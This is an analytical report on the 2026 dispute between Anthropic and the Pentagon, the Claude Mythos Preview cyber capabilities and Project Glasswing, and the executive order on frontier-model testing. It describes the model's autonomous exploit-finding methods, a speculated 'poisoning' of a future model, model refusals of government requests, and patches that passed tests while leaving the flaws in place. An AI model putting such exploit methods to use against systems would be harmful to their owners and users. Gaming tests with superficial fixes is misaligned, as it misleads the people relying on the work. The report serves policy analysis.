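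OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards, which the companies and the press called a "safety layer". In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, and his charge was too sweeping. A safeguard can make a model refuse a request, which Anthropic's unenforceable promise could not do, but only if the model recognizes what the request is for. It may not recognize a surveillance program that has been divided into many routine database queries.

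In early March, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording to their contract against the deliberate use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The change narrowed the gap with Anthropic's position more on surveillance than on weapons. The Pentagon was evidently willing to mention both subjects in a contract as long as the law still set the limits on what it could do.

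### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. He used two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts.

Congress passed the first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant faults in military computers. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding forces, to reduce the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" such a system. He must first consult officials, find in writing that milder measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

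The second, section 4713 of title 41, comes from a 2018 law on the security of the government's supply chains. It defines the risk more broadly, covering what "any person" may do to a product and adding "manipulate" to the list of harmful acts. An agency must normally notify a supplier and hear its reply before acting, but may act first if it finds an urgent national security interest. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the court's account of the second designation.

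Under the 2018 law, a supplier can challenge an exclusion only in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and must do so within 60 days. The 2010 law has no such rule, so Anthropic could challenge its designation under that law in an ordinary trial court, together with the posts by Trump and Hegseth. On 9 March it filed the trial court case in San Francisco, where Lin sits, and the other case in the D.C. Circuit. Lawfare knew of only one earlier public use of either power. It accepted that Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view, but expected Hegseth's designation to fail in court.

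### Lin's rulings in San Francisco

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's instruction, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. DW reported that the injunction would take effect after seven days to give the government time to appeal. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means. On 2 April the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides later asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the decision in Washington.

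In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin went further and held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Her evidence was mostly the government's own words. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, in which he wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The punishments also came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

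The government said it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe it. The limits had been in place for two years without anybody calling them a security risk, and the private emails had stayed polite. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Courts give the government more freedom when it buys than when it regulates people, but Lin thought a ban on private companies' dealings with Anthropic went well beyond choosing a supplier.

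Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by not giving it notice or a chance to reply. Anthropic therefore had no chance to correct a basic technical error in the memo. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during combat, but Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no way to do so, and the government did not contest it. By summer the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

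Lin read "sabotage" and "subvert" in the statute as covering hidden attacks, not a company that openly argues over a contract. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He told Congress that milder measures were unavailable but did not discuss any. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that Hegseth's order to contractors had no legal basis.

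Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. She found Anthropic entitled to have the designation canceled and to a permanent injunction. She left the wording to another order and refused to delay the injunction for a week.

Her finding of retaliation is strong for the order to contractors and the government-wide ban, which no security worry about Claude could explain. It is more debatable for the designation itself. Hegseth's ultimatum concerned the contract terms, and he had offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed, which suggests the refusal mattered to him at least as much as the publicity. But the ultimatum also weakens the government's claim that Anthropic was dangerous. If the company might sabotage military software, signing a contract would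 not have made it safe.

### The D.C. Circuit

The D.C. Circuit, which handled the other designation, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They had not yet decided whether it was lawful, and called the questions "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. The court agreed to hear the case quickly.

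The April decision confused people because Lin had blocked a designation two weeks earlier. She had blocked only the designation under the 2010 law. The designation under the 2018 law stayed in place, so contractors still could not use Claude on defense contracts, as MeriTalk explained, but they could use it for other work.

At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen Henderson, called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

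In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas began with Anthropic's open acknowledgment that it trains Claude to follow a set of principles and to refuse some tasks. Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. In one known case, in 2025, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Katsas also cited the dispute over the use of Claude in an overseas operation. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build its own limits into a later model, and that the 2018 law covers such a risk.

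Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. In his view, the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision afterward. He thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling conflicts with Lin's partly because the statutes differ. A law about what an "adversary" may "subvert" does not easily apply to an American company with a security clearance, while a law about what "any person" may "manipulate" could more easily cover one. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott, neither of which was before the D.C. Circuit. But the two courts disagreed about motive after looking at the same events, which the wording of the statutes does not explain.

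Katsas was right that training shapes what a model will do, and that a buyer can't inspect the result the way it would inspect a truck. But every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only its distrust of Anthropic set Claude apart. On the majority's reading, an agency could probably designate any AI supplier that had argued with it about terms. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade group CCIA, makes this complaint on behalf of technology companies. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, so its alarm is unsurprising, but contractors do have reason to wonder which disagreements with an agency could now get them designated.

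In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argued that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The objection has some force because "manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data theft in the statute, and courts often read a general word in light of the specific words before it.

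### The position in late 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He based his prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favorable to the executive. That is a small sample, and the full court rarely rehears cases.

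| Government measure | What it did | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's instruction, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out in March and found it retaliatory in August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, 27 February | Barred the military's suppliers from any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it in March and held it unlawful in August |
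| Designation under the 2010 law, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Lin blocked it in March and held it unlawful in August |
| Designation under the 2018 law, 3 March | Excluded Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | The D.C. Circuit left it in force in April and upheld it in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The last row is enough to keep Claude out of defense work. Lin's rulings protect Anthropic's other business by allowing defense contractors to use Claude for their commercial customers and civilian agencies to buy it, though they don't require either to do so. The September decision did not overturn her judgment. Appeals from her rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit.

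Meanwhile the Pentagon went ahead with removing Anthropic's products from its systems. On 5 March its chief information officer had given every part of the department 180 days, until 1 September, to do so. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The removal extended to Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyze intelligence and find targets. This is the Pentagon's own account, and it is hard to reconcile with April reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

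A victory before the full D.C. Circuit would let Anthropic compete for defense work again, but the Pentagon would not have to resume using Claude. It could still choose suppliers that accept all lawful uses of their models.

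## Claude Mythos and the White House meeting of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it to the general public. The model could find flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them, often without human help after the first instruction. Ten days later, Amodei met the president's chief of staff at the White House to discuss the model.

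### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), attributes the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone. Anthropic did not train it specifically for hacking. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them.

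In one experiment, Opus 4.6 tried to exploit flaws that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser. The flaws were in the part that runs JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, it got 181 working exploits and 29 partial successes. These exploits worked only against the JavaScript component, which has further protections around it in a real browser. In a separate case, Mythos combined four flaws in a browser and got past such protections.

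Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data enters the programs, and graded the worst crash it caused on a scale of one to five. At level five, the attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and went no higher, while Mythos reached level five on ten fully patched programs.

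In tests on known flaws, the model may have seen the answers in its training data, so the researchers also had Mythos look for "zero-days", flaws that the software's developers don't know about. They put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet and asked Mythos to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies of the model then each examined one file, identified possible mistakes and ran the program to check them. A final copy discarded reports that were wrong or trivial.

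Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues described were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Such an error may only crash the program, but sometimes an attacker can use it to run commands. The team concentrated on these errors partly because an automatic tool can check whether they are real, which rules out any that a model made up.

The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It allowed a stranger to crash a machine over the network. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, for 16 years. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw, but the researchers doubted that anyone could build a working attack on it. An exploit that gave a stranger full control of a FreeBSD file server was more worrying, as was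 a combination of Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take over the machine.

A thousand runs of Mythos on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen other problems. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. Mythos did not always succeed. For example, it found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

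Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first scouting to full control, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

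The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run real one because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but drew no conclusion about whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial site, although Anthropic reported in May that the model had since completed both.

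### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic expected models like Mythos to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers would use them to remove flaws before shipping their code. It worried about the period before that. Software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos had found by April. A public release would have let anyone search for the rest. Anthropic also had no safeguards strong enough to keep attackers from misusing the model.

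Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organizations, under a program it described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 11 launch partners were three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three hardware makers (Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom), three network and security companies (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use Mythos on their own code and on open-source code, and were to share what they learned where possible. Anthropic chose the partners itself in April.

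Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The credits cost Anthropic less than the same amount in cash would, and they get large customers used to a product they will later have to pay for. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash for open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

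On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it moved the members into a larger program with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

### The banks and the federal agencies

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury. Many of them were already in Washington for a board meeting. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cites people familiar with the discussion, who said the two men wanted banks to know about the risk from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the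 meeting on Fox News and said Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks", according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

The guest list comes only from unnamed sources. OODA Loop, a security news site that relayed Bloomberg's reporting, listed the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend, though his bank was already a Glasswing partner.

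Officials also urged the banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to a Bloomberg story that the Miami Herald ran as *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. So the Treasury was recommending a product from a company that the Pentagon had blacklisted. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were testing Mythos by 17 April.

The Treasury also wanted to use Mythos to hunt for flaws. Civilian agencies were free to buy from Anthropic, because Judge Lin had blocked Trump's government-wide ban in March, but they were unsure whether they should. On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the chief information officer at the White House budget office, emailed them about the model but, by both press accounts, did not give them permission to use it. Bloomberg reported that he wrote that the office was setting up protections that could allow agencies to begin using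 Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* described the email more cautiously, as a reply that the office was looking into the matter.

It is less clear which agencies already had the model. An unnamed Anthropic official told Bloomberg that the company had briefed senior officials before the launch, including staff at CISA and CAISI. CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos by April. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two unnamed sources who said the NSA was using it, and one administration official claimed that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic's products. The NSA did not publicly confirm the report.

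If the report was right, part of the Pentagon was using a model from a supplier that the Pentagon was describing in court as a danger. The two positions are not quite contradictory if the NSA was only studying what a hostile state might soon be able to do, but they are much harder to reconcile if it relied on Mythos to protect its own networks, which was how most organizations with access used it.

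Early reports conflicted on whether CISA had access to Mythos. Axios reported on 17 April that the agency was testing it, but four days later Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) cited two sources who said it had no access. The second report fits better with a later Defense One story, summarized in Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool*, which said that CISA received full access only around 10 June.

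CISA, the agency that helps power plants and banks defend themselves, got the model about two months after some of the largest companies in the country. Axios could not tell whether turmoil at CISA had caused the delay. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, had just told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

### The meeting of 17 April

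Amodei went to the White House on Friday 17 April, and Anthropic confirmed that he had met senior administration officials. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, took part, and others told Axios that Bessent did too. *White House Hosts Anthropic CEO as U.S. Weighs Controlled Access to Mythos*, a weaker source from the news aggregator Particle.news, also lists Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Axios did separately report that Cairncross was negotiating wider access for civilian agencies.

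Almost everything known about the participants' aims comes from anonymous sources. One source told Axios that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government (*Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026). A Trump adviser said the matter had gone up to Wiles because everyone was complaining, and that Wiles was to hear Amodei out and "start to plot a way forward". Bessent reportedly accepted that Anthropic was a private company but saw "a role for government to play".

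TNW's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* pointed out that Anthropic wanted to limit the damage the blacklisting was doing to its other business. The company had hired consultants with connections to Trump's circle. TNW described a possible deal in which civilian agencies would get Mythos for defensive work and the administration would withdraw or narrow the designation. CISA got the model in June, but the Pentagon kept the designation in place.

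Afterward the White House called the meeting "introductory" and "productive and constructive". It said the participants had discussed working together, "shared approaches and protocols" for the technology, and how to balance innovation with safety. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reported that the White House planned similar conversations with other AI companies. Anthropic also called the discussion productive and listed cybersecurity, America's lead in AI and AI safety as shared priorities. Neither side announced that any agency would get access. When reporters in Arizona asked Trump about the meeting that day, he said he had "no idea".

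A White House official, speaking anonymously before the meeting, gave the administration's position on testing. The official told the Associated Press that any new technology the federal government might use would need a technical period for evaluation (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, published in Fortune). The official did not say how long the period would be, who would do the testing or what a model had to pass. The condition applied only to the government's own use of a model, so an AI company that sold nothing to the government could have ignored it.

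Officials disagreed about Anthropic. One told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's products, citing the Energy Department, which worries about Chinese attacks on the electric grid. Another accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". Trump sounded friendlier on 21 April, saying that Anthropic was "shaping up" and that a deal with the Pentagon was possible, according to a Reuters report cited in VPNCentral's *NSA reportedly uses Anthropic’s Mythos despite Pentagon blacklist*.

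### Flaws found, reported and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that by 22 May the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results, because companies often patch their own products without announcing each flaw.

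More is known about open-source software. Anthropic scans it directly and publishes running totals on a dashboard. The security site Openwall (2026) recorded some of the May figures, and the November figures come from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
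| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. Most of the other possible flaws had never reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those reviewed as real. The maintainer then has to write and release a patch. A model can speed up finding flaws far more than it can speed up the work of a volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings.

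In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Some maintainers patch quietly, so Anthropic was probably missing some fixes. And the people who fix open-source software were already so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason is now much weaker. The 90 days have passed for every flaw reported by 22 May, yet the total number of patches in November was less than half the number of those flaws. Some of the early reports may have been duplicates, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

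Anthropic partly dealt with its bottleneck in checking reports by passing that work on to maintainers. In October it introduced a free, opt-in scanning service for open-source projects (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked to receive everything, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In November Anthropic lowered its count of reports because many described the same flaws, as it acknowledged in *About this dashboard* (2026).

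Curl, a data-transfer tool built into many products, shows the burden this places on a maintainer. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine still needed a decision. That is a much worse record than 94.2%, partly, perhaps, because the definition of a real flaw differs. The outside firms count a bug as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. A maintainer also knows whether an attacker could ever reach the faulty code. Still, curl is only one project, and years of scrutiny have probably left it with few easy flaws to find.

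It would help if models could also write the patches. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on six serious, complicated flaws in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. Both models seldom closed every route to a flaw without also changing how the program behaved. Some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Six hard cases can't show how models do on routine flaws, and the researchers did not test Mythos. But the results are a good reason to keep an experienced programmer in charge of the patch, so the shortage of people would still be a problem.

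Companies can fix their own code faster because they have paid staff and don't need to persuade someone outside the company to act. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product had patched more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos. TNW (2026) reported that in August Anthropic put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security, partly to pay for patching. The June order included the government's plan for coordinating repairs, the vulnerability clearinghouse.

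### Was the danger overstated?

In June the security researcher Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details.

The most persistent critic has been Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Nine days after the launch, he could connect Glasswing with only one CVE, an entry in the public catalog of known flaws, according to CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026). In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic by November, about 0.5% of the year's total, and just 217 fixes.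 He found that attackers had used only two of the 442.

Some of Garrity's numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The 217 fixes are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the company's dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German comparison of the two sets of figures, noted this difference and added that neither includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco patched silently in their own products. The single CVE in April meant little, because finders normally keep a flaw private until there is a patch. A low number of attacks could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that Glasswing was working and defenders were finding and patching flaws before attackers learned of them.

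Garrity's claims about severity are better supported. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Agreement was lower in larger samples. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for 62%. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Totals of "critical" flaws based on the model's own ratings are therefore too high, perhaps by almost half.

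Schneier's claim about other models is partly right. Anthropic itself acknowledged that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. The evidence that Mythos was different is stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. The best of it comes from AISI, which had no product to sell and saw Mythos complete an attack that no earlier model had completed. Mozilla's count suggests that Mythos was also better at finding flaws, though Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. In place of the missing details, Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that it can't later invent or alter one, but the fingerprint doesn't let anyone judge a flaw before the details come out.

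David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering six months earlier, took the threat seriously. He said on his podcast that people always had to ask whether the company's warnings were a tactic, but that this one was "more on the real side", because a model that gets better at coding will also get better at finding bugs and combining them into exploits.

The skeptics have shown that Anthropic's severity ratings were inflated and that Glasswing repaired open-source software slowly, but not that Mythos was safe to release. Its safety would depend mostly on what attackers could do with it against companies that are slow to install patches, and AISI's results on weakly defended networks suggest that they could have done a lot. Anthropic never claimed that its lead would last. Jack Clark, its policy chief, said in April that Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would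 have similar ones within a few months. He expected Chinese models that anyone could download to catch up 12 to 18 months after that.

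## The executive order of June 2026 on frontier models

On 5 May 2026, four weeks after the Mythos announcement, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the Commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan. It then had agreements with five large American developers, but not with Meta.

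### What the CAISI agreements allow

As under the 2024 agreements, CAISI's staff can test a model before and after its release. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said developers frequently hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. If a model with its usual safeguards refuses to write a working exploit, testers can't tell whether it could have written one. They need to measure the model's full ability because an attacker who finds a jailbreak or steals the weights could use all of it.

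People from other agencies can take part in the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of security specialists, regularly comments on them. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. NIST did not say how many took place before a release, when a developer can still fix a problem before anyone exploits it.

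Whatever CAISI finds, the developer decides whether to change the model and whether to release it. NIST mentioned only one effect on products, "voluntary product improvements", and gave no example.

### The canceled signing of 21 May

The White House was meanwhile preparing an executive order. Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, reported for the Associated Press that Mythos had alarmed the banks and that some of Trump's allies wanted a better way to get such models to trusted security experts. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*.

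Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said Trump "just hates regulation" and called the order "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Politico also reported that Trump was short of top executives for the ceremony because some companies planned to send more junior people.

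According to most accounts, the main part was played by David Sacks, who had left his job as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in late March. Sacks called Trump on the Thursday, according to press accounts cited by Fortune (2026). Officials had believed that he supported the order until he began raising concerns the night before, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report in Gulf News. He reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down, and that a voluntary review could one day become compulsory.

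The roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are less certain. The Washington Post reported that calls from them and Sacks had persuaded Trump. Axios also reported that they spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the Post's account false. He said he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterward.

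According to Semafor, the three men won over the White House by appealing to officials who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. This account could be true even if neither Musk nor Zuckerberg called Trump in time, though it doesn't fit Musk's claim that he didn't know the contents. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and the denials come from people with an interest in the matter. Musk's company had signed one of the CAISI agreements two weeks earlier, so it would be odd for him to object to early testing itself.

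The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI favored the voluntary system, while The Information reported that technology companies had pushed to shorten the government's access from 90 days to 14. Days before the planned signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative supporters of the president had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

### What changed between the draft and the order

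The 90-day review in the draft order was voluntary, and 90 days was the maximum. Under the full draft, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, agencies were to design "a voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" give the government access for "up to 90 days". A developer could have offered less time or stayed out. The draft also contained the clause against mandatory licensing that later appeared in the order. Early reports made the review sound stricter. SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that the draft "called on" developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release. It may have been describing an earlier version, but it also said participation would be voluntary.

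Trump signed the order on 2 June, 12 days after canceling the first signing ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the signed order and the earlier draft "nearly identical". A line-by-line comparison shows only two differences apart from small changes of wording: the maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce secretary joined the list of officials to consult, where the draft had named only the director of NIST.

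The opponents therefore won a shorter period in a program that no company had to join. This did not reduce the risk that Sacks reportedly feared, that a voluntary process might become compulsory. But it made the program easier to run. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had counted six model releases in a recent three-month span. If all six developers had used the full 90 days, the testers could have had six models to examine at once. With 30 days, they would usually have had about two.

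### What Trump ordered

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns the government's own defenses. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Pentagon and the committee overseeing national security systems 30 days to make cyber defense a priority. CISA also had 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and to help state and local authorities and small operators get security tools, including, "where appropriate", covered frontier models. The White House budget office was to look for grant money for AI that finds flaws, and the personnel office was to expand hiring of security specialists.

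The order also gave Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director. Companies could choose whether to take part. The clearinghouse was to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm that reported flaws were real, and coordinate patches. One industry source asked Axios what Treasury knew about the subject. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that the choice of Treasury might reflect Scott Bessent's large role in AI policy since Mythos.

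Section 3, on frontier models, gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmark and the voluntary framework for early access. The benchmark was to be a standard set of tests of how well a model can hack, with the threshold for covered frontier models.

The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would not cover a model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI, which the order doesn't mention, could still test such a model under its own agreements.

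The NSA director makes the final decision on the benchmark after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others at the Pentagon. The order is less clear about who designates individual models. It tells officials to "determine the threshold" for designation and gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, which, read strictly, covers only setting the threshold. A later passage lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets the threshold, but doesn't say who answers. Since the order names nobody else, the natural reading is that the NSA director also designates individual models. Designation by itself puts no duty on the developer.

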